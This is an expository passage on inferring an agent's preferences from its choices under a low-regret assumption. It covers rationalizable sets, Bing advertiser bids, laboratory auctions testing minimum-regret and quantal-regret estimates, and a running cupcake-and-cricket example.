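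Learning makes an agent's choices depend on its past, but so does a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and the test can't separate the two. Longer gaps between trials may help. It is better to observe several children and count each child once. If each of eight children is at least as likely to take fewer cupcakes over time as to take more, the chance that all eight take more in the last twenty trials than in the first twenty is at most 1 in 256, however repetitive each child is.

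The observer can also simulate an agent without the suspected pattern and see whether the pattern appears anyway. Birch, Johnson and colleagues (1991), in *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake*, measured everything that 15 children aged two to five ate on six days. The calories a child ate at a given meal varied from day to day by 33.6% of the average, but the child's daily total varied by only 10.4%, and a big meal usually came before a small one. The researchers concluded that children adjust each meal to the one before. Hanley and Hutcheon (2010) then simulated children whose meals were independent, and these children's daily totals were also much steadier than their meals, because a sum of independent amounts varies less, in proportion, than the amounts themselves. With six equal and independent meals, the 33.6% would fall to about 14% for the daily total, which accounts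 for most of the drop to 10.4%.

### Whether choices settle with experience

Assuming that people learn is of little use unless their choices usually settle with experience. The best way to check whether they do is to run experiments where the experimenter already knows what the options are worth.

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 646 people spent a small budget on imaginary fruits for 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which the experimenters converted into money. Participants started with only a noisy guess at each fruit's value, and learned the true value by buying at least one unit. They could also buy bread, which they knew to be worth 65 points.

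In the first round, about 42% of people bought the bundle that was best according to what they believed. In the last round, 65% of those who played 10 rounds and 69% of those who played 20 did so. Some of the early choices of other bundles were sensible, because trying an unpromising fruit can be useful if it turns out to be good and is available again later. But the last round has no later rounds in which to use what was learned, and around a third of people still didn't buy the best bundle. In 21% of all choices, people took a fruit they had tried when they knew that another available fruit was worth more.

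In nearly two thirds of these errors, the better fruit was worth less than 10 points more than the other. An observer who ranked the fruits from late choices would therefore sometimes get the order wrong, but mostly between fruits of similar value. People who departed from their beliefs in the last round did no worse on average than people who didn't, and both groups earned about 95% of the maximum possible. But even careless shoppers would have done fairly well, since every fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points.

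Delaney and colleagues also counted reversals, where someone takes more of A than B in one round and more of B than A in another. From the sixth round on, the share of people who reversed an earlier choice fell by about 0.6 percentage points per round. When they included the earlier rounds, they found no decline. They reasonably explain that people can't contradict themselves until they have made some choices, but because the decline appears only when the early rounds are left out, it is weaker evidence of learning than the growing match with beliefs.

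Many people's choices also settled before they had tried every fruit. After 20 rounds, only half had tasted them all, and three quarters had tried nothing new in the last five rounds. An observer should therefore check that the agent has tried each option before treating a steady choice as a preference. The child meets this condition because it ate ten crickets.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants, by contrast, got no feedback on what a lottery paid until the end, so they could learn only by thinking about the choices. All of them saw the 15 menus in the same order in the first and last of the five rounds, and in a random order in between. The share of people who never declined to choose and whose choices fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the fifth. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

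A person could choose consistently and still not get what they want, by following a simple rule that serves the wrong end. But at two menus, one lottery was better for anyone who likes money. For example, two lotteries each gave a 30% chance of 20 pounds, but one added a 60% chance of 10 pounds and the other only 50%. The number of people who took a plainly worse lottery fell from 21 in the first round to 9 in the last. When people had chosen differently from a pair in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked them which lottery they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen later. They named the later choice in 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%. This fits the idea that the later choice is the better guide to preference, though people may have just remembered what they had picked a few minutes before.

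Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested a rival explanation for changing choices, indifference. Someone who takes one lottery on Monday and another on Tuesday may not care which one they get. If we count every switch as indifference, 80 of the 308 people were perfectly consistent across all 75 decisions, and 46 of these 80 would have looked inconsistent otherwise. So if the child keeps switching back and forth between the foods, that is as much evidence of indifference as of slow learning. A lasting change from one food to the other is better evidence of a preference.

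They compare the rounds using Fisher's exact test, which wrongly treats them as if different people had taken part in each. Ignoring dependence overstated the evidence from one child's trials, but here it probably understates the evidence, because people who are consistent in one round tend to be consistent in the next, and a test that compared each person with themselves would use this.

Dohmen and Gerasimou report that earlier, smaller experiments on repeated choices between lotteries had mixed results. Hey (2001) gave 53 people the same hundred choices in five sessions on different days, and found no evidence that they became more rational. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) tested whether students moved towards expected utility theory, which ranks a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its payoffs. Students did so when they played out each lottery after choosing it, but not when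 they could only think about their choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) did find that thought alone brought improvement in 54 students, who made the same 20 choices four times. Regret also fell with experience in an experiment with advertising auctions. So choices often settle, but not reliably enough for an observer to assume it without checking the record, especially when the agent doesn't see the results of its choices.

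### People who cannot say what they want

Infants, unlike adults choosing between lotteries, can't tell an observer which option they prefer. Davis's study of infants is the closest real case to the child with the cupcake and the cricket. She offered 15 infants 33 foods, let them eat as much or as little of each as they liked, and followed two of them for four and a half years.

Davis chose infants between six and eleven months old because they had never eaten ordinary adult food and had not picked up older people's ideas about it. Most records begin after the agent has already learned, but she could watch from the first spoonful. According to Discover's *Are We Born Craving a Balanced Diet?*, nearly all of the infants tried every food, and they soon began to reach for some foods and neglect others, which is the pattern an observer hopes for.

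However, Davis also reported that the infants' tastes "changed unpredictably", and one breakfast consisted of a pint of orange juice and some liver. An observer who treated every meal as the same situation would have to call many of these choices inconsistent. They may have been, but an infant that has eaten eggs for three days may also get less out of another egg. In that case, the payoffs changed from meal to meal, and the meals should not all be grouped together. To distinguish these explanations, someone would need to sort the meals by what each infant had recently eaten. But Davis published very little of the data for individual children, and her more than 36,000 daily records appear to be lost.

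Behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how consequences change what people do, face a similar problem with people whose disabilities prevent them from speaking. They usually begin by offering items in pairs and noting which one the person reaches for. They prefer pairs because someone offered one item at a time may reach for every item. This produces a ranking, but a person can rank music above a toy car without caring much about either.

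The analyst therefore tests whether the item is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes people do more of whatever brings it about. Suppose a woman presses a switch about twice a minute when nothing happens. The analyst then plays ten seconds of music after every press, and over several sessions her rate rises to nine presses a minute. When presses no longer produce music, her rate gradually falls back to two. The rise is evidence that the music is worth the effort of pressing, which the pairs alone could not establish. The analyst can also play the same amount of music at times unrelated to her pressing. If she still presses nine times a minute, the music may just make her more active.

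Here the analyst relies on the learning assumption by treating the change in how often the woman presses the switch as evidence of what she values. But analysts define a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, so if a person learned to do things that brought outcomes she didn't want, those outcomes would still count as reinforcers. To conclude that the woman *wants* the music, the analyst still has to assume that she learns to get what she wants.

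## Bounding a preference from low regret alone

An observer who assumes that the child has low regret can turn the fifty trials into a range for the payoff gap. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let $d$ be the cupcake's payoff minus the cricket's, and suppose the child's average regret per trial is at most $e$. Over the fifty trials, its average regret is $0.2d$ if $d$ is positive and $0.8|d|$ if $d$ is negative. Neither average can exceed $e$, so

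$$-\frac{e}{0.8} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{e}{0.2}$$

The observer still has to choose $e$. A natural option is to cap total regret at the square root of the number of trials, because the regret bounds for Hedge and similar rules grow at that rate. For fifty trials the cap is 7.07, or 0.14 per trial, and $d$ then lies between −0.18 and 0.71.

So the child may still prefer crickets, but by at most 0.18 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. If an observer has some other reason to think that the child's preference is stronger than that, they can conclude that the child prefers cupcakes. Otherwise, they can still serve cupcakes, knowing that the child loses at most 0.18 a day if this is a mistake.

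The range depends heavily on the limit:

| Limit on total regret over fifty trials | Reason for choosing it | Range for *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The child never errs | 0 only |
| 4.2 | Guarantee for Hedge, which sees both payoffs every day | −0.10 to 0.42 |
| 7.1 | Square root of the number of trials | −0.18 to 0.71 |
| 21.9 | Guarantee for Exp3, which sees only the payoff of the food it takes | −0.55 to 1 |

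Exp3 is a version of Hedge that sometimes picks an option at random to learn about it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound on its regret that comes to $2.63\sqrt{TK \ln K}$ over $T$ trials with $K$ options. Such guarantees hold for the worst possible sequence of payoffs, and fixed payoffs are much easier to learn. If each food always tasted the same, a child could try each one once and then stay with the better one, and its total regret would never exceed the size of the gap. So the last row, where the range is almost useless, may not suit a real child, even though the child's information is like Exp3's. The mathematics doesn't determine which limit does, so any limit the observer uses is an assumption about how competent the child is.

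Watching for longer narrows the range at only one end. Suppose the child keeps taking cupcakes until the thousandth trial, so that it has still eaten only ten crickets. The square-root rule now allows a total regret of 31.6. If the child preferred crickets, it would have made 990 mistakes, so the gap could be at most 0.03. But if it prefers cupcakes, its ten crickets add up to a regret of at most 10, even if the gap is 1, so the limit no longer rules out any positive gap. The observer is now nearly certain that the child doesn't strongly prefer crickets, but knows less than before about how strongly it might prefer cupcakes.

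### The order of the choices

When payoffs are fixed, regret is a sum with one term for each option. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write it (on average, since their payoffs are random) as

$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i \, n_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best option and $n_i$ is how often the agent took it. The sum leaves out the order, so all of the roughly ten billion ways to arrange ten crickets among fifty trials give the range from −0.18 to 0.71.

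Using a stricter measure called swap regret doesn't recover the agent's preference order either. Swap regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first, such as taking a cupcake whenever it took a cricket. With fixed payoffs, the best replacement is always the best option, so swap regret and ordinary regret are equal.

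The order does matter if the observer requires regret to stay under the limit throughout the record and not just at the end. Here is what the square-root rule implies after each block of ten trials:

| Trials so far | Limit on regret so far | Crickets so far | *d* is at most | Cupcakes so far | *d* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 6 | 0.53 | 4 | −0.79 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 9 | 0.50 | 11 | −0.41 |
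| 30 | 5.48 | 10 | 0.55 | 20 | −0.27 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 10 | 0.63 | 30 | −0.21 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 10 | 0.71 | 40 | −0.18 |

These limits must all hold, so $d$ lies between −0.18 and 0.50. The upper end falls to 0.50 because the child ate nine crickets in its first twenty trials, when the rule allowed little regret. If $d$ were larger, a child this competent would have given up crickets sooner. If the trials had happened in reverse order, with the crickets at the end, the range would still be −0.18 to 0.71.

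This observer can therefore infer something about the size of the preference from the order, but almost nothing about its direction. The narrower range also requires a stronger assumption, that the child was already doing reasonably well after ten trials. That is a fair assumption about a computer program, since Hartline notes that programmers can modify Hedge to keep its guarantee without knowing how many trials there will be, but it is less obviously fair about a child who has never seen a cricket.

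### Keeping every pair that fits

An observer who doesn't know how much regret to allow can treat the regret level $e$ as a second unknown. The rationalizable set then contains every pair of a payoff and a regret level consistent with the observed choices. For the child, it contains every $d$ and $e$ for which $e$ is at least $0.2d$ and at least $-0.8d$. On a graph with $d along the horizontal axis and $e$ along the vertical axis, this is the region on or above a lopsided V with its tip at the origin.

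Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) introduced the set in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* to study advertisers who bid for places next to search results. For each search, the search engine multiplies each advertiser's bid by a score and ranks the advertisers by the result. An advertiser pays only if the person clicks on its ad, and the price is roughly the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The observer can't see each advertiser's value per click, $v$, but sees everyone's bids and knows the rules. The observer can therefore calculate how many clicks an advertiser would have received, and what those clicks would have cost, if it had made a different bid against the same rivals.

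If the advertiser had always bid $b'$, its average clicks per auction would have changed by $\Delta P(b')$ and its average cost by $\Delta C(b')$. Its average payoff would therefore have changed by $v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b')$. The advertiser's regret is at most $e$ if no fixed bid would have improved its payoff by more than that, so for every $b'$,

$$v \, \Delta P(b') \;\le\; \Delta C(b') + e$$

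Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.05 more clicks per auction and cost 0.06 dollars more. Then $0.05v$ is at most $0.06 + e$, since an advertiser with a very high value should have bought the extra clicks. Suppose also that a lower bid would have lost 0.04 clicks and saved 0.03 dollars. Then $0.04v$ is at least $0.03 - e$, since an advertiser with a very low value should have taken the saving. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 0.75 and 1.20 dollars. If its average regret is up to 0.005 dollars, the range widens to 0.625 to 1.30 dollars.

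Every alternative bid gives one inequality of this kind, which keeps only the points on one side of a straight line in the graph of $v$ against $e$. The points that satisfy every inequality form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the set also lies in the set. For any level of regret, the possible values therefore form a single interval, and a computer only has to go through the possible bids to find its ends. Nekipelov and colleagues point out that rationalizable sets in other games can have any shape.

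An advertiser's record can also refute the assumption of low regret. If the higher bid in the example had cost only 0.03 dollars more for its 0.05 extra clicks, zero regret would require $v$ to be at most 0.60 by comparison with the higher bid and at least 0.75 by comparison with the lower one. No value meets both conditions until $e$ reaches about 0.0033, where $v$ is 0.67. The advertiser therefore has a regret of at least about 0.0033 dollars per auction, whatever a click is worth to it. The child's choices can never rule out low regret, because a child who is indifferent between the foods has no regret whatever it eats.

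The width of the range depends on which alternatives the agent had. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) plots the regret of bidders in a laboratory auction against the values they might have had, and the curves rise more steeply on one side than on the other. Bidders with low values mostly ended up in the low positions and would have had little regret if their values had been even lower, so the lower end of their range is loose. For bidders with high values, the upper end is loose.

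### What money adds

The child fits the same inequality. Always taking the cupcake would have given it 0.2 more cupcakes per trial at no extra cost, so $0.2d \le 0 + e$. Because every cost is zero, an observer who finds a gap $d$ and a regret $e$ that fit can double both and they will still fit. The choices therefore limit the gap only relative to the regret, and the range of 0.71 came from the scale of 0 to 1 that the observer imposed. The advertiser's costs are in dollars and stay the same when the observer tries a larger value, so doubling the value and the regret no longer guarantees a fit.

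Money would do the same for an older child with pocket money. Suppose that crickets are free, and that cupcakes cost 20p on 25 days and 60p on the other 25. The child learns to buy a cupcake on the 20p days and eat a cricket on the 60p days. Always buying cupcakes would have given it 25 more at 60p each, and never buying them would have given it 25 fewer and saved 20p each time. If it has no regret about either alternative, the child values a cupcake at between 20p and 60p more than a cricket. Even if it could have done better by 5p a day, the range is 10p to 70p. That is still entirely above zero, so the observer knows that the child prefers cupcakes and roughly by how much.

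This works only if a penny is worth about the same to the child every day, and if the child understands what else a penny could buy. The observer also can't use amounts of money to determine which of two children likes cupcakes more, since one of them may care less about money.

An observer who can pay the agent can narrow the range further. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a search in which someone offers a low-regret agent a payment for taking a particular action and keeps the offer in place for a batch of trials. The next offer is lower if the agent mostly takes the action and higher if it mostly doesn't. Each batch halves the range that can contain the payment at which the agent would switch to the action. The batches have to be long because a low-regret agent can ignore even a generous offer over a few trials.

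### How much data the set needs

In practice, the observer of a search engine can't replay every auction and has to estimate the changes in clicks and cost from a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that with $N$ sampled auctions, the distance between the estimated set and the true one shrinks at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$$

up to a constant factor. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The number $\gamma$ measures how smoothly cost changes with clicks as the bid varies. In the roughest case they highlight, where the relation has no sudden jumps but may have kinks, $\gamma$ is 1 and the exponent is 1/3. Going from a thousand auctions to a million then makes the bound about eight times smaller. An earlier method that assumed a Nash equilibrium would have made it ten times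 smaller, so the observer loses little speed by making the weaker assumption.

However, the theorem is about sampling error, not the width of the range. Even with unlimited data, the observer in the example above could conclude only that a click is worth between 0.75 and 1.20 dollars at zero regret. Hartline points out that an analyst who can calculate the result of every alternative bid has no sampling error. An analyst who can't may still be able to estimate those results if the bidders explore enough and the analyst knows how likely they were to try each bid.

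Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, find the best possible estimation rates for a similar problem, in which an observer sees only two players' actions and wants to estimate the set of all pairs of payoff functions that could explain them. But they assume that the players are at or near a Nash equilibrium, so their rates don't carry over to players who are still learning.

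### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to one week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on Bing. The advertisers were all in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that they used bidding software. Each account had many listings (pairs of a keyword and an advertisement), each with its own bid and value per click.

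They summarised each listing by one point in its rationalizable set, the value at which regret is the smallest share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For about 30% of the listings in an account, that share was below 0.01%. Among the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. Bidding below value makes sense in this kind of auction because a lower position can bring almost as many clicks for much less money. Listings with more regret bid slightly further below their value, which the researchers read as a sign that the advertiser was still experimenting.

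The 30% figure means only that, for each of these listings, some value per click would leave the bids with almost no regret. The true value may be different, and then the true regret is larger. For the other 70%, no value that stayed constant during the week would leave so little regret. Whatever constant value a click had, a typical advertiser in this group gave up at least a fifth of what it could have earned with one fixed bid. The researchers think that these listings were still learning. But a value that changed during the week would also look like regret, and they suspect this happened in the few listings where bids seemed to exceed the value of a click. They also write that half of the listings had reached a stable state, which doesn't match their own count of 30%.

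The 60% figure is even less secure. It depends on choosing the value with the least regret, and when even the least regret is large, many other values fit almost as well. Nobody knew what the clicks were worth to these advertisers, so the study can't show whether the inferred values were right. It does show that low regret is a usable assumption on real data, and that the assumption fits some bidders much better than others.

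Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extended this approach beyond advertising to other games and used it to infer each seller's costs from prices on an online marketplace for used smartphones. They found lower markups than on centralised platforms.

### What low regret cannot reveal

Without money, even unlimited observation may not reveal the size of a preference. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* with an agent that takes the same option on every trial. Its options might all be worth the same, or its usual option might be worth 1 and every other option 0. The agent makes the same choices and has no regret in either case, so an observer can't tell which is true.

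A child who always takes the cupcake could have flat payoffs, with a payoff gap of 0, or peaked payoffs, with a gap of 1. The child's choices are the same in both cases, so the observer has to make the same guess. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other guess is further off in one of the two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask for a new guess on every trial and add up the errors. In the worse of the two cases, the total grows in proportion to the number of trials, so the average error never shrinks. They conclude that the most an observer can hope to learn from a low-regret agent is which option is best. In this example, the observer learns only that the cupcake is at least as good as the cricket, because the two are equally good if payoffs are flat.

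One might object that this agent isn't a learner. It has low regret only because it happened to start with a good option, and it would have kept eating cupcakes even if the cricket had been better. The definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use allows such an agent, since it requires low regret only under the agent's actual payoffs. An observer could instead assume that the agent would have had low regret whatever its payoffs were, which might make the inference possible.

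But Guo and colleagues give a counterexample to this stronger requirement as well. Their agent explores at random for a number of trials proportional to $T^{2/3}$, then commits permanently to whichever option looked best. Its average regret shrinks to zero for any fixed payoffs. Over fifty trials, a child following this rule might choose at random for the first fourteen, eating about seven crickets, and take a cupcake on each of the remaining 36. The child learns and its choices improve, but it would do the same whether the gap was 0.05 or 1, because the length of its exploration was fixed in advance.

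The example also shows why it is hard to rank the options that the agent rejected. Guo and colleagues remark that an observer can rank options by how often the agent chose each, but below first place this works only if the agent gives up bad options sooner than mediocre ones. If the child had also been offered apples, it might have eaten five crickets and four apples in its fourteen random trials, and the difference would be due to chance.

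To learn the size of a preference, the observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent learns or errs, as well as how well it does in the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the payoffs of every option if the agent's choices approach Boltzmann choice with a known precision, because such an agent keeps taking the worse options some of the time.

### Copying the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' positive result for low-regret agents comes from a simple method. On each trial, the observer guesses that whatever the agent chose last time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Someone who acted on these guesses would copy the agent's choices one trial late. The copier's first choice is arbitrary and adds at most 1 to the copier's regret. After that, the copier makes the same mistakes as the agent, so if the agent's total regret is at most $f(T)$, the copier's is at most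 $1 + f(T)$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that a similar method works when the agent moves between several situations.

Someone who copied the child would eat the same ten crickets and perhaps one more on the first day. By the end they would reliably choose cupcakes, but only because the child does, since the method takes no account of how good either food is.

The guarantee covers the run of guesses as a whole, not the last guess, which might copy a slip by the agent. An observer who has to give a single answer is safer choosing the option that the agent took most often. With two foods, that option accounts for at least 25 of the 50 choices. If total regret is at most 7.07, the food taken most often can be worse than the other by at most 7.07/25, or 0.28. For the child's record the limit is 0.18, because the child took the cupcake 40 times.

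An agent with low regret may not be the best source for a single recommendation. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) distinguishes the total regret an agent builds up while choosing from its simple regret, which is how much worse its final recommendation is than the best option. When payoffs are noisy, an agent with little total regret has rarely tried the options that looked worse, so it may be wrong about them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that simple regret can't fall below $e^{-CR}$, where $R$ is the expected total regret and $C$ is a positive constant. Someone who wanted to know which snack is better, and didn't mind some unpleasant ones along the way, would do better to copy a child who had kept trying both.

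Copying is useful to a helper who will face the same options as the agent and wants to do about as well, such as one ordering the child's snacks. It can't help the child learn faster, since the helper is always a trial behind. If the shop runs out of cupcakes and the child has to choose between crickets and apples, the helper has nothing to copy, and its guess that both are worth 0 doesn't help it choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that knowing only the best action "might not be very useful in practice", and would prefer to infer payoffs that still lead to good choices when the environment changes.

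Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, had already gone some way towards this. They worked at Google, which wanted to predict how advertisers would respond if it changed the rules of its auctions. In their model, each option has a cost that everyone can see and that changes over time, and a value that only the agent sees. Repeating the agent's last choice can be a bad idea here, because the costs may have changed since. They show that an observer who never sees the values can still choose with a total regret of at most

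$$O\!\left(k^4 \, (f(T)+1)\, \log T\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of options. Average regret shrinks to zero if the agent learns quickly enough, but the price is high. With two options, an agent whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, and a hidden constant of 1, the bound doesn't fall below $T$, which is the most an observer could lose if payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, until about 27,000 trials. Search engines run that many auctions all the time, but no child eats that many snacks.

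## Choosing one estimate and testing it against known values

To set a minimum bid, a search engine needs a single estimate of what a click is worth to an advertiser, not a range such as $0.75 to $1.20. It could use the value in the rationalizable set with the least regret, the value with the least regret relative to earnings, or an average of all the values that gives more weight to those with less regret. Bids from a real market can't show which estimate is most accurate, because the search engine never learns the true value. But in a laboratory auction, experimenters can set what a click is worth to each participant, estimate those values without looking at them, and then check which method came closest.

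### The value with the least regret

The minimum-regret method picks the value that makes the agent's choices look as competent as possible. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* gives the steps for an advertiser whose value per click could be any whole number of coins from 1 to 60:

1. Suppose that a click is worth $v$ to the advertiser.
2. Add up what the advertiser would have earned from its actual bids at that value.
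3. For every fixed bid from 1 to 60, add up what the advertiser would have earned by making that bid in every auction against the same rival bids. Keep the highest total.
4. Subtract the actual earnings from the highest total to get the advertiser's regret at $v$.
5. Do the same for every other $v$, and choose the one with the lowest regret.

The method is useless for the child with the cupcake and the cricket, because regret is always lowest when the payoff gap is 0.

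In their study of Bing, Nekipelov and colleagues used relative regret, which is regret divided by what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the child's case, if the cricket is worth 0 and the cupcake is worth $d$, always eating cupcakes would have earned $50d$, so the regret of $10d$ is 20% of that. If the cupcake is worth 0 and the cricket is worth $d$, the regret of $40d$ is 80%. The observer would therefore infer that the child prefers the cupcake, but not by how much, because the relative regret is 20% whether $d$ is 0.01 or 1.

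For an advertiser, the value with the least relative regret can be above the value with the least plain regret, but never below it. At any lower value, plain regret is at least as large and the best fixed bid would have earned less, so the ratio of the two is higher. If minimizing plain regret overestimates the advertiser's value, minimizing relative regret therefore overestimates it by at least as much.

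### Averaging over the whole curve

Nisan and Noti illustrate the case for averaging with a game from an experiment by Selten and Chmura (2008). One player chooses Up or Down while the other chooses Left or Right. For the first player, Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right, while Up pays nothing against Right and an unknown amount $x$ against Left. In one session of 200 rounds, the four results had these frequencies:

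| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7% | 4% |
| Down | 61% | 28% |

An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium can work out $x$ because the first player must then be indifferent between Up and Down. The other player chose Left 68% of the time, so the average payoff would have been 9.32 from Down and $0.68x$ from Up. These are equal when $x$ is 13.7. The minimum-regret method, restricted to whole numbers, gives 13, where the player's average regret is 0.12 per round.

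At the true payoff of 10, the player's regret is 0.33, hardly more than at 13. But at 16, which is equally far from 13, the regret is 1.47. If people often make small mistakes and rarely make large ones, $x$ is more likely to be a few points below 13 than a few points above it.

The quantal regret method makes use of this lopsidedness by averaging over every candidate value:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sum_v v \, e^{-\lambda R(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda R(v)}}$$

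Here $R(v)$ is the agent's average regret per round if the true value is $v$, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights fall as regret rises. With $\lambda$ at 3, the estimate in the example is 10.2. The estimate approaches the value with the least regret as $\lambda$ grows, and approaches the plain average of the candidates, which does not depend on the agent's choices, as $\lambda$ shrinks to 0.

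Nisan and Noti suggest guessing the smallest difference in payoff that the players would care about, perhaps 3% of a typical payoff, and setting $\lambda$ to its inverse. If one value implies more regret than another by this amount, it gets about 37% as much weight.

The formula resembles Boltzmann choice, but it applies to a whole history of play rather than a single choice. Nisan and Noti derive it by assuming that a player is exponentially less likely to produce a sequence of actions the more regret it involves. They also have to assume that the constant that makes these probabilities sum to 1 is the same for every value, and they concede that this isn't a reasonable model of the world. So the weights can't be trusted as probabilities, and the best argument for the method is how well it does in experiments.

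For the child, the method is more informative than minimum regret. If the observer starts by treating every gap from −1 to 1 as equally likely, the estimate is 0.24 when $\lambda$ is 10, 0.11 when it is 33, and 0.04 when it is 100. All of these favour the cupcake, but their size depends on $\lambda$, which the observer made up. The estimate also doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. Because $R(v)$ is an average per trial, the estimate is the same for a child who takes 40 cupcakes in 50 trials as for one who takes 4,000 in 5,000.

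### An auction with known values

Noti, Nisan and Yaniv ran an auction experiment in 2014 that later allowed researchers to test these methods. They divided 120 people into 24 sessions of five. Each session had 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. Each auction sold five advertising positions, with the chance of a click ranging from 2% in the worst position to 38% in the best. The experimenters randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click to the five people in each session. They told participants their own values in half of the sessions, and in the other half participants had to work them out from their earnings.

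The experimenters also compared two payment rules that both rank bidders by their bids but charge different prices. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, each bidder pays for the loss that its presence causes the others, and bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. In a generalised second-price (GSP) auction, which is more common in practice, each bidder pays the next bid below its own for every click, so the best bid depends on what the others bid.

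No participant's bids settled, even in the VCG sessions where people knew their values and had a simple best policy. Participants changed their bids increasingly often during the session, but their regret fell. By the end, it was around 15% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, and for all five values it was significantly lower in the last third of the session than in the first. Assuming an equilibrium would therefore have been clearly wrong, while assuming low regret would have been only moderately wrong.

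*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* estimates everyone's value from the last 750 auctions and compares the estimates with the assigned values:

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Minimum regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| GSP | Minimum regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.6% |

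The error is the square root of the average squared percentage error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The minimum-regret method had an ordinary average error of about 18% in both formats.

In the VCG auction, an economist would use the average bid as the estimate, since people should bid what a click is worth to them. The minimum-regret method did just as well without using that fact. In the GSP auction it had the lowest error, but the difference was statistically significant only against the method that assumes an equilibrium in every auction. Just 13.3% of the auctions fitted that equilibrium, so the researchers had to adjust the rest before using the method, as its inventor had done with real data. Without the adjustments, the equilibrium method's error would have been 26.8%, nearly as low as minimum regret's.

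None of these methods was accurate. Ignoring the bids and guessing 30.5 coins for everyone, the middle of the list from 1 to 60, would have given an error of about 27.5%. That is smaller than the error of either equilibrium method in the GSP auction and only slightly larger than that of minimum regret. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers knew the true values when they chose the list. The minimum-regret estimates also rose with the true values on average, which a constant guess can't do. So the bids contained some information about who valued clicks more, but most of the difficulty was in estimating how much each bidder valued them.

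### Why the low values came out too high

The errors were largest for the people with the lowest values. In the second half of the session, people with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what they could have earned with the best fixed bid, while people with a value of 21 lost more than half. People with low values lost few coins because they couldn't earn much, but they lost them by bidding too high, which made their bids look like those of people with higher values.

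In the GSP auction, the minimum-regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true value on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. This is more than the true value of the next group up. The equilibrium methods overestimated the low values too. In the VCG auction, minimum regret also underestimated the highest value, so the estimates were closer together than the true values.

The experimenters assigned the values at random, so the poor results of people with low values can't be due to their education or character. The researchers suggest that bidding sensibly frustrates people with low values because it mostly leaves them in the worst positions. These people keep trying to win, although winning costs them more than it brings in.

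If participants enjoyed being at the top of the page, their high bids served a real preference, though not one for coins. The experimenters controlled what a click paid, but not how much anyone liked winning. An estimate of 29 coins may therefore misstate what a click paid but be closer to what the participant wanted. Whether or not participants enjoyed the top position, an observer who reads the estimates as monetary values will consistently overestimate what a click paid the weakest bidders.

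Longer practice might have helped, but the gap between high and low values persisted throughout the 25 minutes. High regret therefore does not always mean that an agent has only just begun to learn, which was the explanation Nekipelov and colleagues had suggested for some Bing listings.

### Three corrections

The researchers tried removing the most extreme bids, but this slightly increased the error. They had more success with three other corrections.

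Averaging the minimum-regret estimate with the average bid lowered the error in the VCG auction from about 23.4% to 21.7%, because the two methods' errors differ somewhat.

Another correction used each bidder's usual position. If a bidder in a GSP auction was most often in last place, the researchers divided the estimate by 1.37, and they made similar adjustments for the other positions. The errors fell substantially. A real observer can see who is usually last but can't calculate the 1.37 without knowing the true values, so the researchers treat the improvement only as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve. An observer could borrow the figure from this experiment, but would then have to assume that companies spending their own money overbid by the same proportion as people in a 25-minute game.

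The remaining correction requires only what an observer can see. It averages all the candidate values, weighting each in inverse proportion to its regret. This also reduced the error significantly, but it can't be used as it stands if a value implies zero regret, because that value's weight would be infinite. The exponential weights of quantal regret don't have this problem.

### How much averaging helps

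Nisan and Noti tested quantal regret on the same auctions and on all 108 sessions of Selten and Chmura's experiment, which covered 12 different games. In each game they hid one payoff at a time and tried to recover it. The errors below are in payoff points for the games, where payoffs ran from 0 to 22, and in coins for the auctions:

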